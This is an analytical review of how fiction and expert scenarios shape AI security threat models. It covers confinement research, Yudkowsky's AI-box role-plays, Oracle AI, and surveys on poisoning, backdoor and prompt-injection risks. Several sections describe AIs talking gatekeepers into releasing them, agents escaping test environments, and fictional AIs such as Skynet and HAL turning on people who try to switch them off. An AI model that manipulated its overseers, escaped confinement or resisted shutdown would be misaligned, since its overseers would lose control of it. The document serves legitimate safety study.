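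Dunn Cavelty and Holloway found that people are usually the underlying problem even in the "machine out-of-control" group, which includes *Tron*, *WarGames*, *Ghost in the Shell* and the *Matrix* films. The tyrannical program in *Tron* was a chess program until a corrupt executive expanded it to run his company and hide his secrets. In *WarGames*, officials rely on the computer because they think humans are too slow and emotional, and its designer leaves a back door open. The machines in *The Matrix* were peaceful until humans attacked them.

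These plots complicate the worry, raised earlier through Rehak's work, that talk of machines with intentions diverts attention from the organisations behind them. They are surprisingly sensible as threat models because they raise questions that also apply to a real AI agent: who gave the system its authority, who changed its purpose and who left it open to access. But Dunn Cavelty and Holloway interpreted the films without testing viewers, so their work doesn't show whether anyone learns to ask these questions, and an engineer may well remember the spinning red demon head in *Tron* and forget the executive.

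The search terms may also have skewed the result, because searching for words about hacking will favour stories that contain hackers, and so human wrongdoing or carelessness. After settling on their three groups, the researchers looked for other films that didn't fit and found none, but a search for "artificial intelligence" or "robot" might have found more films in which machines go wrong by themselves.

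They also give examples of borrowing in both directions. Practitioners used to call the boy's dialling technique in *WarGames* "hammer dialing" or "demon dialing", and after the film they called it "war-dialing". In the other direction, the plot of the fourth *Die Hard* film, in which criminals shut down America's essential services, comes from a *Wired* article about information warfare, so an engineer who finds the film realistic may be recognising his own profession's predictions.

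### Stories that experts tell

Security experts have written many disaster stories themselves. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) examines "cyber-doom scenarios", hypothetical stories in which a cyberattack cripples essential services and causes the economy or society to collapse. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who said he could "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people. A 2010 book by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake describes an attack that wrecks the country's infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands. Also in 2010, CNN televised a war game in which a worm spreading between mobile phones seriously disrupted essential services.

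Lawson assumes for the sake of argument that such attacks would work, and asks whether they would cause collapse. His best evidence comes from the Second World War. Between the wars, air strategists in Britain and America argued that bombing would cause panic and paralysis in industrial cities because they depended on so many connected systems. The bombing was terrible, but the cities kept functioning. Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war than before it. Even in Hiroshima, people restored power to some areas within a day and ran some of the trams.

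Blackouts are a closer comparison. In August 2003 the power failed for two days across an area of the United States and Canada with 50 million people. The blackout cost between four and ten billion dollars, and one report attributed up to eleven deaths to it. A sociologist who walked around New York during it saw no panic and no rise in crime. Within minutes local people were directing traffic at most junctions.

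Two days is short, and a winter blackout lasting several weeks could go much worse. Lawson also reasons by analogy, like the people he criticises. He answers the objection that deliberate attacks are different by pointing out that air strategists said the same when they dismissed a series of fairly harmless blackouts in New York in the 1930s, and the war proved them wrong. Johansmeyer (2025), who comes from the insurance industry, later used case studies to argue that fears of unrest after a cyberattack on the grid may be misplaced. When he showed people the historical cases, they asked him about riots.

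Lawson says the use of these scenarios seems to have influenced policy, and mentions a White House cybersecurity coordinator and the military's Cyber Command. The timing fits, but he also lists real attacks on Estonia, Georgia and Google from the same few years, any of which could have persuaded officials. His older example is better. According to the historian Tami Davis Biddle, fear of a massive German air attack weighed heavily in Britain's decision not to go to war against Hitler sooner. If Biddle is right, a catastrophe imagined by experts rather than novelists influenced that decision.

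Lawson also connects the scenarios to a fear of "technology-out-of-control" that is much older than computers. Early in the twentieth century, Americans worried that "wire devils" would use the telegraph to crash the economy. Rogue-AI films draw on the same fear, so a security team that imagines a machine going out of control may not have got the idea from a film.

Some people defend frightening stories as a way to get a complacent audience to act. In *Cyber security fear appeals*, Renaud and Dupuis reviewed research on frightening messages and found disagreement about whether they help at all. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that warnings of imminent catastrophe may have been reasonable 22 years earlier but rejects them now.

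### Analogies and where they fail

Less dramatic language can also mislead. *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (Betz and Stevens, 2013) examines comparisons so familiar that people barely notice them. It draws on published work and workshop discussions with policymakers and other specialists.

Thinking of cyberspace as a place is intuitive, and it helps a minister think about protecting online trade the way an earlier government protected shipping. Officials sometimes go further and call cyberspace a global commons like the high seas. But people built cyberspace and can switch parts of it off, and a person, company or state owns every cable and computer in it. A minister who forgets this will look for a military response when talking to the owners might be enough.

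Defenders have taken useful ideas, such as quarantine, from the comparison with disease. The comparison is inaccurate about infection, because a computer virus does nothing until the operating system runs it, whereas a biological virus can force its way into a cell. It can also hide that somebody wrote the virus for a reason. Betz and Stevens point out that experts disagree about how much these flaws matter: Bruce Schneier thought the metaphor accurate "for once", and another group of researchers called it "seriously misleading".

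Military language draws the harshest criticism. Words such as "perimeter", "defence" and "payload" suggest an enemy smashing through a wall, but the defence analyst Martin Libicki observed that "there is no forced entry in cyberspace". A destructive message can enter only by a route that the system allows, and an AI agent can leave only in the same way. Anyone who pictures a breakout will want a thicker wall, but Libicki's remark suggests listing the routes that the configuration already permits and closing the unnecessary ones.

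Betz and Stevens conclude that such comparisons have shaped computer science and increasingly form the basis for policy. They show convincingly where each comparison fails, but give much less evidence of what anyone decided because of it. They quote a practitioner who admitted that "our initial assessment of the hacker threat was wrong", because governments had prepared for attacks by other states and underrated politically motivated hackers. Military language may have encouraged that mistake, or officials may have planned for the enemies they already knew. They also note that air forces describe cyberspace as somewhere to "fly, fight, and win" when they want responsibility for it. In such cases, the air forces probably wanted the budget before they adopted the metaphor.

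### Blackwall

In March 2025 the Estonian security company BotGuard raised €45 million and renamed itself Blackwall. According to ITKeyMedia, its co-founder and chief technology officer, Denis Prochko, chose the name as a reference to the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which the Blackwall is a digital barrier that protects the network from rogue AIs.

The company's main product, GateKeeper, is much more ordinary. It is a reverse proxy, a server that receives visitors' requests on a website's behalf. SiliconANGLE's *Blackwall reels in €45M for its AI-powered reverse proxy* (2025) explains that GateKeeper checks the data inside each request, as well as the address information on the outside, against a set of rules. It forwards acceptable requests to the website's own server and blocks the rest. Because outsiders deal only with the proxy, they also find it harder to discover what software the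 server runs and where its weaknesses are. Blackwall sells GateKeeper to hosting companies, which run websites for other people, and includes an AI tool that helps administrators choose rules for each site.

The attacks that GateKeeper blocks were familiar long before the current AI boom. In a denial-of-service attack, many machines send more requests than the site can handle. In a brute-force attack, a program tries one password after another. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a box meant for other input, such as a password, hoping the site will run them. GateKeeper also detects scrapers, which copy a site's content without permission. A bot is a program that makes requests automatically, and many bots contain no AI.

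GateKeeper has little to do with the threat in its maker's name. Webhosting.today (2026) reports that crawlers collecting material for AI companies use up bandwidth and processing power that hosting companies have to pay for. In March 2025 the network company Cloudflare counted more than 50 billion crawler requests a day, just under 1% of the web traffic it handled. But a crawler that takes every page on a site is normally doing what its operator wants, so it isn't a rogue AI. If a website owner's own AI agent started deleting files from inside the network, it might never send a request through GateKeeper, which checks requests coming in from outside.

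The company has other explanations for the name. Blackwall's *BotGuard Raises EUR 45mm Round B Led By Dawn Capital* doesn't mention the game, and says the name reflects a commitment to "fortifying digital landscapes against malicious threats". Shoko Nagao, a sales executive, told Webhosting.today that the company had outgrown "BotGuard" because it now offered more than protection from bots. These explanations are compatible with the game being the source, since the firm may have wanted a broader name and Prochko may have known a good one from the game.

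The game can't have supplied the company's original threat model. The firm says it began after bots kept attacking a small website where Prochko shared vegetarian recipes, about six years before it took the new name. Its language has since moved closer to the game's. Announcing another $100 million in October, Blackwall (2026) declared that "The internet is no longer human" and that agentic AI was rapidly taking over. But the company still manages web traffic for hosting firms, and the announcement puts malicious bots at 66% of all bot traffic, the same figure as in the March 2025 announcement. AI agents had also become far more common by then, so the new wording may owe more to the market than to the game.

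A company's name is therefore poor evidence of what its engineers worry about, and better evidence of what its founders enjoy and expect customers to remember. The rules that come with GateKeeper are a better guide to Blackwall's threat model, since somebody had to decide that each of those threats was worth blocking. If the company began to sell a product that detects agents disobeying their own operators, it would be worth asking Prochko whether the game influenced that decision.

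### Other names

Not all founders of AI-security firms take their company names from fiction. Lazarus (2026), a journalist at *Fortune*, asked the founder of a start-up called A, which sells an AI-powered attacker to large organisations, about its name. The founder, Torati, said it stood for a return to first principles, meaning the attacker's point of view, and admitted that coming first in the alphabet doesn't hurt. The name is more informative about the product than "Blackwall", but only with that explanation.

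Names that do come from fiction needn't refer to rogue machines. Nvidia's garak, a free tool that tests language models for weaknesses, shares its name with Elim Garak, a spy turned tailor in *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, and its documentation quotes his advice to practise lying constantly. The name also stands for "Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit". A habitual liar's name suits the tool quite well, since it tries to catch models giving false or forbidden answers. Palantir, the data-analysis company, is named after the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, which badly mislead two of the people who rely on them.

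"BotGuard" probably described its maker's threat model more accurately than any of the other names, and the company dropped the name because it wanted to sell protection against more than bots.

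## The debate about keeping an AI in a box

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre, considered a customer who wants to run someone else's program on confidential data. The program, which Lampson called a service, could do its job perfectly while passing the data to the service's owner. The customer could complain about wrong answers, but a leak would generally leave no sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

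Data can leak through storage that others can read, through a legitimate message such as the bill, or through a covert channel. A covert channel is a side effect that nobody intended as a message, such as the load the program puts on the computer. Lampson thought a service with no memory and no contact with other programs would be safe, but he considered total isolation "quite impractical". He suggested confining any untrusted program the service calls and letting the customer determine what goes into the bill and the side effects. If that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for limiting how much leaks.

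Lampson's paper already uses the vocabulary of imprisonment. It describes data escaping from confinement and a misbehaving program that ends up "trapped as a result of an attempt to escape". But in the paper only the program's owner has a motive, which is to get the data. Security engineers still study the problem in this form. *Confinement Problem*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, starts with Lampson and goes on to virtual machines, sandboxes and covert channels.

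### The program becomes a prisoner

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, described confinement from the program's point of view. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) responded to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in at home with a limited data link to "masters" who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner. Given enough time, Vinge thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

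Lampson has the reader take the view of a customer worried about what a program might do, while Vinge puts the reader in the place of the prisoner, who naturally wants to get out. The thought experiment doesn't explain why a machine would want to escape, because readers supply that motive themselves. Vinge partly recognized this problem. He distinguished a human-like mind running very fast from a really different kind of mind, and admitted that most speculation was about the former.

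Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. This objection to built-in rules is a claim about markets. It doesn't depend on imagining the AI as a prisoner, and would apply equally well to ordinary software such as a payroll program. Vinge also acknowledged his debt to fiction. He cited a Greg Bear story in which the world changes within hours, and suggested that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the problem.

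### The role-plays

AI boxing means keeping a powerful AI safe by limiting its contact with the outside world. By 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was tired of hearing people propose sealed hardware with a single text channel to the programmers. When he replied that a superhuman AI could talk its way out because "Humans are not secure", they would say that they could always just refuse. In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Yudkowsky announced on a mailing list that he had tested this twice, playing the AI himself against a human "gatekeeper".

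The game has an unusually clear link to a film. *AI-box experiment*, an article on a wiki hostile to Yudkowsky, quotes him on *The Silence of the Lambs*, in which the murderer Hannibal Lecter talks a fellow prisoner into suicide. Yudkowsky recalled thinking, "Let's see him do it over a text-only IRC channel." (IRC is an old chat system.) The wiki treats this as the game's origin, which is slightly more than the quotation supports. If the wiki is right, the model for the AI in the box was a skilled human manipulator rather than a robot.

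Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second game. The players talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper lets the AI out voluntarily. Afterwards, both players reveal only the result unless they agree otherwise.

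Yudkowsky agreed to pay the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if they kept him in the box, but both let him out. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to do the same. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. The wiki quotes him as saying he stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Russell Wallace, one of the gatekeepers who beat him, said he had taken the question seriously but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

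Three wins in five games is a success rate of 60%, but five games are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%, so the results are consistent with a player who usually fails and with one who nearly always succeeds.

Even that interval is valid only if the five games were comparable and the gatekeepers typical. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, but he relaxed it for the later, richer challengers. All of them had sought him out. He won both low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes games. This is weak evidence that gatekeepers resist more when more money is at stake, because even if the stakes made no difference, three wins placed at random among five games would include both low-stakes games three times in ten. The gatekeeper who lost the third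 game later said that he had tried to be indifferent to the money, and that he would bet against Yudkowsky in a randomly chosen high-stakes game.

Later players had mixed results too. To find out whether an earlier win was skill or luck, a player called Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders as opponents and lost to both. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a loss from the Gatekeeper's side. Justin Corwin ran 26 trials with no time limit, and LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded, reports that Corwin got out in many but not all of them. Approaching the subjects himself avoided relying on people eager to take on Yudkowsky, but it meant that Corwin chose the subjects.

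Secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. In July 2002 Yudkowsky explained that he didn't want readers to look at a transcript and decide that they would have held out. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives complete control of a computer). He was probably right about how readers would react, but without a transcript nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would work in a laboratory or to one that only makes sense in a game. The list of trials in LessWrong's *AI boxing* includes one published log, and people who follow these games have noticed that gatekeepers who win are more willing to publish.

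A contributor to Byzantine Laser's *The AI Box Experiment*, a 21-post discussion on a role-playing game's forum, wondered whether Yudkowsky had made the games up. Another, who knew some of the players, thought them sincere but wanted someone to do the experiment properly and publish it. That seems fair, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Still, when a reader asked what the games proved, Yudkowsky replied that they showed people were wrong to say nothing could convince them if they didn't want to be convinced. A single honest success is enough to refute that claim, and the first game was one if its gatekeeper was sincere. His opponent had only human abilities, and a more persuasive AI would presumably do at least as well.

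The success doesn't show how often people would give in, or that a gatekeeper who releases an imaginary AI would release a real one. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than $10, though a real AI might also offer real benefits. Even a low success rate could matter, because an AI might talk to its keepers every day. If each conversation had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the AI would have about a 63% chance of getting out within 100 conversations.

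Yudkowsky didn't want people to confuse his experiment with entertainment. When the researcher Anders Sandberg offered to try the idea on his gaming group, Yudkowsky asked him to label it as role-playing. Role-players want both sides to have a fair chance, he wrote, whereas the experiment could legitimately have shown that the AI had no chance of winning.

### Simulated worlds and oracles

*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes his plan for a better box, in which AI would evolve inside simulated worlds that people create and monitor. One of the rules was "no red pills". In *The Matrix*, a red pill gets the hero out of a simulated world. The security researcher Joanna Rutkowska had already used the name Red Pill in 2004 for a small program that detects whether it is running in a virtual machine.

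In the version he published in 2010, Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that nobody can observe is no use to anyone, and observing it lets information out. An AI that learned enough about human psychology could get its observers to release it, so its makers would also have to stop information from leaking in. Chalmers cited the role-plays in a footnote on this point. He thought that a superintelligent AI that wanted to get out almost certainly would, but that simulated worlds were still a sensible precaution with earlier, weaker systems.

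Lampson had faced the same trade-off when he called total isolation impractical. He responded by listing the channels and deciding who should control each one. Chalmers did some of this too, but much of his argument depends on what the AI knows and wants. Unlike Lampson, he also worried about the welfare of the confined AIs, since switching off a simulation full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide.

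*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines a more modest design, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. Bostrom suggested the name, which comes from a much older kind of story. The paper finds considerable challenges in controlling even this limited AI. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, it covers physical security, the risk of the oracle manipulating the people who consult it, and which questions are safe to ask. It also discusses designing the AI so that its goals don't depend on whether certain events happen.

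Some of the proposed defences would have been familiar to Lampson. LessWrong's summary of strategies from this paper and another of the same year includes restricting inputs and outputs, and periodically resetting the AI's memory. Lampson had asked for a program that kept no memory between calls. The image of the AI as a prisoner had changed how people talked about confinement much more than it had changed these precautions.

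### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky objected to other people using films in their arguments. He complained in 2007 that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half of his listeners started with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* defines the resulting fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story.

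1. Storytellers and forecasters have different jobs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Nick Bostrom: films don't show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, because this wouldn't be much fun to watch, even though it may be likelier than human heroes beating an army of robots.

2. A story has to settle on one course of events. A forecaster can give several outcomes with a probability for each, or admit ignorance. A novelist can't arm the hero with a sword at 30% probability and a crowbar at 20%.

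3. When a question has a vast number of possible answers, most of the work is in finding the few that deserve attention. Anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work.

4. People who don't believe a film still use it as if it were history. They hear about a very intelligent AI and ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

5. The film also sets the terms of the debate. A war between humans and robots makes people ask who will win, and they neglect how many kinds of mind engineers might build and how much depends on the way they begin.

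He concluded that people should argue about AI directly and leave the films out of it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is mostly arithmetic. If a plot depends on five independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 1 in 32, and most films make many more than five. The last two premises are claims about psychology. Yudkowsky supported them with his own conversations and with research on priming, the effect of a brief cue on later judgments. Other psychologists have since failed to replicate some of that research.

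One reader asked whether it was still acceptable to cite a novel in which an AI's moral rules break down under conditions its designer hadn't considered, purely to show how this could happen. This seems reasonable. A story can show that something is possible without showing how likely it is, much as a colleague can suggest a threat at a meeting without estimating its probability. But novelists can also write about impossible things, so somebody has to check whether the scenario could happen, as the *WarGames* screenwriters did when they asked Willis Ware whether their break-in could work. If it could, a team still needs another source for its probability.

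The third premise is a problem even for this modest use of fiction. A team that takes its suggestions from films will mainly consider threats that make good films, and may overlook mundane ones such as an unpatched server.

Yudkowsky's own games provide a little real evidence about whether one person can talk another into something, because nobody scripted the gatekeepers' decisions. Using them this way doesn't break his rule, even if he got the idea from Hannibal Lecter. They provide no evidence about what a superhuman AI would want, since Yudkowsky made that part up.

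### Hatred and indifference

Other people who warn about AI have also tried to distance their warnings from the robots in films. An Effective Altruism Forum contributor who writes as skluug collected some examples. In 2021 a podcast host played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper replied that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and made fun of robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In a 2018 interview with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that everyone was annoyed with journalists who illustrated every article with a Terminator. He said that nobody sensible expected computers to start wanting to hurt people for no reason.

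These writers worry instead about an AI that is indifferent to people. It pursues some goal of its own and harms people because they are in the way or because it gives their welfare no weight. A contributor to the role-playing forum called this "destructive neglect". Chalmers gave the example of an AI that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he didn't expect humans to survive it in the long run.

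skluug, who claims no relevant expertise, thinks that these writers have misremembered the film. Skynet, its defence computer, doesn't hate anyone. It attacks after its operators try to switch it off, because it sees people as a threat. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew because they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. This is close to what AI-risk writers call instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would have similar reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. Other fictional machines do hate people, such as AM in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream".

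skluug seems to be right about Skynet's motive. The post also suggests that advocates deny the resemblance for fear of sounding silly, which is plausible but hard to prove. skluug would rather they used the films, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two asteroid films released around the time efforts to prepare for asteroids were winning political support. People had also just seen a comet hit Jupiter on the news, so the films don't fully explain that support.

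The distinction between a malevolent AI and an indifferent one affects what security teams look for. A team that expects hatred may watch for threats and defiance. But an indifferent agent might delete the backups because it needs the disk space, and its log would look much like that of an ordinary mistake. The indifferent AI is therefore much closer to a mundane risk than the malevolent one is, although it is still assumed to have a goal, unlike an accident.

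### Persuasion, permissions and the night janitor

Talking staff into granting access, known as social engineering, is one of the oldest tricks in computer security. To that extent, the box debate drew attention to a real weakness. A threat model is bad if it assumes a sealed computer is safe because its operators can always refuse to let the AI out, and the role-plays are a memorable way to correct that assumption.

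However, Yudkowsky's rules exclude most of the other weaknesses. Only the gatekeeper can release the AI, and the gatekeeper is authorized to do so. Yudkowsky mentioned that with lax security a real AI might persuade "a night janitor with a cellphone", but he set that case aside. The AI doesn't win if the gatekeeper grants it a restricted internet connection, even one that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Inspecting the AI doesn't help the gatekeeper, because the person playing the AI decides what any test or examination of the source code reveals.

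These rules made sense because Yudkowsky wanted to test one claim about persuasion, not a whole security system. He also suggested variants with committees, gatekeepers who could release the AI but had no authority to do so, and a judge to decide whether the AI had tricked its way out. He said he didn't have time to run them. Most people who heard about the game therefore heard about a version with one gatekeeper, one way out and a very persuasive AI.

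Some of the best criticism of that arrangement came from the role-playing forum for a science-fiction game. One member passed on a colleague's observation that real prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time and very rarely get it. Their guards work within a system that checks decisions and punishes disloyalty. Another member pointed out that prison psychologists talk to inmates without having the keys to the cells. These fans had taken a fictional prison seriously and arrived at what security engineers call separation of duties, which means that no single person can complete a sensitive action alone.

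The role-plays don't show how well requiring two people to agree to a release would work. Suppose the AI's chances of persuading each person are independent. If it can persuade 15% of people, requiring both to agree cuts its chance of release to about 2%, but if it can persuade 95%, its chance is still 90%. Yudkowsky's five games are consistent with either rate of persuasion. The assumption of independence also favors the two-person rule, because the same AI is arguing with both people.

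A contributor to *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* hoped that AI-safety researchers weren't devoting too much effort to defences against persuasion "simply because it is more intellectually stimulating work". The hostile wiki considers security lapses and deception the bigger concern. Neither gives figures. Specialists do seem to have considered more than persuasion. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom dealt with physical security as well as manipulation, and LessWrong's definition of boxing lists keeping the AI from interacting with the world as the first challenge and keeping it from persuading anyone as the second.

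The people in this debate were mostly philosophers, futurists and hobbyists. Their writings don't show that any company moved money from access controls to training staff to resist a persuasive AI, or the reverse. The idea of the box more plausibly misled people who learned about containment from the role-plays and had never heard of Lampson.

The box is also a poor picture of how companies use AI now. The AI in Yudkowsky's dialogue sits in sealed hardware with one channel to its programmers. The email agent in the earlier example starts with an account, a set of folders and an internet connection, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to let it out. Even the agents that got out of test environments in 2026 had tools, unlike the AI in the role-plays. For such systems, Lampson's approach of listing every channel, including ordinary ones such as the night janitor, and deciding who controls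 each is more useful.

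## What interviews and surveys of practitioners show

Few people in the debate about boxing AI worked in computer security. Researchers have questioned security practitioners and people who build AI systems, but they have asked some about stories and others about threats. No known study has measured both how much fiction practitioners have absorbed and what they put in their threat models.

### The stories AI researchers know

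Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's *What AI researchers read* (2022) is a pilot study of what twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom read for leisure. In *AI & SF?*, a message to an academic mailing list, McCarty (2022) passed on the pair's complaint that empirical studies had been lacking, although people had remarked on the link between AI and science fiction for decades.

The interviews suggested that literature plays a role in what researchers study, why they enter the field, and how they form communities, explain their work, think about ethics, and picture future societies.

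*Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of how researchers relate fiction to their work. One researcher named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to work on robot minds. Another, who worked on network technology, said *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface but hadn't supplied their research ideas. A major British AI centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a hint to read them. Interviewees mentioned Andrei Tarkovsky's films and Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* on ethical questions, and Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy on possible futures. A researcher who worked on computers and emotion credited Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of people.

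Interviewees mentioned a much wider range of stories than those about killer robots, though *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* also came up. Many had an awkward relationship with such stories, which sometimes influenced them but which they also had to know to talk to the public. A researcher might use a film as an example, or as a starting point for explaining why it is nothing like the science.

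A researcher who mentions Skynet may therefore be expressing a fear or preparing to rebut one, and counting film references doesn't show which. People who aren't researchers may have less knowledge to weigh against what the films show. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants responded to the term "AI" by describing science-fiction films, including examples such as Skynet and HAL.

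Dillon doubts the neatest stories of fiction's influence. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, although people often say he invented it in his fiction. One of his novels did affect the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who tried and failed to design a space elevator during six months with scientists at a national laboratory.

The interviews are decent evidence that AI professionals take up ideas from fiction. But the twenty interviewees were AI researchers, not security staff, and they probably recalled more literary influence when talking about their reading than they would have when talking about their work. Dillon's examples include a choice of career and thoughts about an interface, but none in which someone withdrew a permission or bought a defence. Of the six areas, ethical thinking and picturing the future are the most similar to asking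 what could go wrong with a system, but they still differ from it considerably.

### Attackers who live mainly in research papers

Threat models can also become unrealistic for reasons unrelated to fiction. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared the access that attackers have in academic papers with the access that real companies give outsiders. They took the six most studied attacks and used published reviews to establish what each requires. They then asked 271 people who work with AI in industry whether a third party could access the training data, model, inputs or outputs in one of their own projects.

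| Attack | What the attacker does | Respondents who gave outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data to make the model worse | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Alters training data so that a chosen pattern later triggers a mistake | 4.7% |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model misjudges it | 34.6%, or 4.1% if the attacker also needs the model itself |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by studying its answers | 35.3% |
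| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out sensitive features of the training data from the model's internals | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible somewhere, but the papers often overestimated what attackers could do. The clearest example is the number of queries an outsider can send to a model. Of 40 papers on model stealing, 25 described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most of the others allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

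The papers still have some use, since an attack that needs 50,000 queries will work on a company that doesn't limit queries. Grosse and colleagues also estimated that an evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 29% and 44% of the models in their sample.

Their result on poisoning is less certain. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues estimated that at most 10.7% of respondents took that much of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. But their published questionnaire had no option between "10%-15%" and "25%-50%", so it may have undercounted respondents in the middle range, such as those with a figure of 20%.

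Academic habit explains these gaps better than science fiction does. All six attacks have human attackers, and membership inference hasn't been the subject of a popular film. Grosse and colleagues suggest that researchers may have ended up studying moderate numbers of queries because they try to make each new attack need fewer than the last. Companies build models into larger systems, but researchers tend to study a model by itself, presumably because that makes it easier to run experiments and compare them with earlier work. The survey had no questions about fiction, so its results can't rule out an influence from it, but they can be explained without one.

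The attackers imagined in academic threat models may also be getting more realistic. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports how people use chatbots, including whether they upload files, share sensitive data or try to get around a refusal. Behaviour assumed in technical threat models turned out to be common enough for organisations to take into account, although most of it need not end in a successful attack.

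Grosse and colleagues also found no significant correlation between years of work in AI security, their measure of knowledge, and what they call practical threat models. By this they mean the access a company actually gives to its data, models and outputs, not the dangers its staff have in mind. They ran 56 tests and set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

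The finding isn't too surprising, because a company that sells translations to the public has to let the public send it text, however much its engineers know about evasion. But it suggests that changing what practitioners know or worry about may not change the system. If years of professional experience have no visible effect on who can query a model, a film seems unlikely to have one by influencing the same engineers. The film might have more effect on a director who controls the budget.

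The survey has the usual limits. Grosse and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers between April and July 2023 through social media, professional forums and personal contacts. Of the 271 participants, 70 left some questions unanswered, and about one in seven worked in cybersecurity. The survey excluded people who only used tools like ChatGPT, so the results describe older kinds of machine learning much better than today's AI agents.

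Earlier interviewers had found practitioners fairly unprepared. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and his colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020 and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. In 2022 Lukas Bieringer and colleagues studied practitioners' mental models of attacks on these systems. A year later Jaron Mink and colleagues examined why companies deployed so few defences, and took their title from an interviewee who said "security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". This evidence suggests that practitioners more often gave attacks on AI too little thought than worried about the wrong ones. Grosse and colleagues add that low concern may have been partly reasonable, because so few companies gave outsiders much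 access.

### What security staff and developers worry about now

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on security staff. It reports interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, with 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The interviewees came from 17 organisations and included analysts, engineers, managers and red-teamers, who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses.

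The interviewers first let people raise their own concerns, and later asked them to rate five risks of using language models in their work: made-up answers, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance, meaning too much trust in the model's output. People rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview. They feared that a tired analyst would accept a wrong answer and miss a real attack. One manager thought staff would skip one review, then another, until the model was making more and more decisions and "we are not even noticing it". In this scenario, humans can lose control to a machine even if it has no goals of its own.

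Thurner and colleagues had left prompt injection and other attacks on the model off their list, but many interviewees brought them up. Red-teamers worried especially about tools with powerful permissions. One had found a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that let him see every employee's salary. The reported concerns don't include a model with aims of its own.

That absence is only moderately informative, because the list had steered people towards other risks and many of the tools they discussed wrote reports or answered questions rather than acting by themselves. The interviewees had also all used language models and volunteered for the study, so they may have been keener on the models than their colleagues were. The precautions they described may not reflect what they do. Almost all mentioned having a model look up trusted documents before answering, but only one reported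 using this method.

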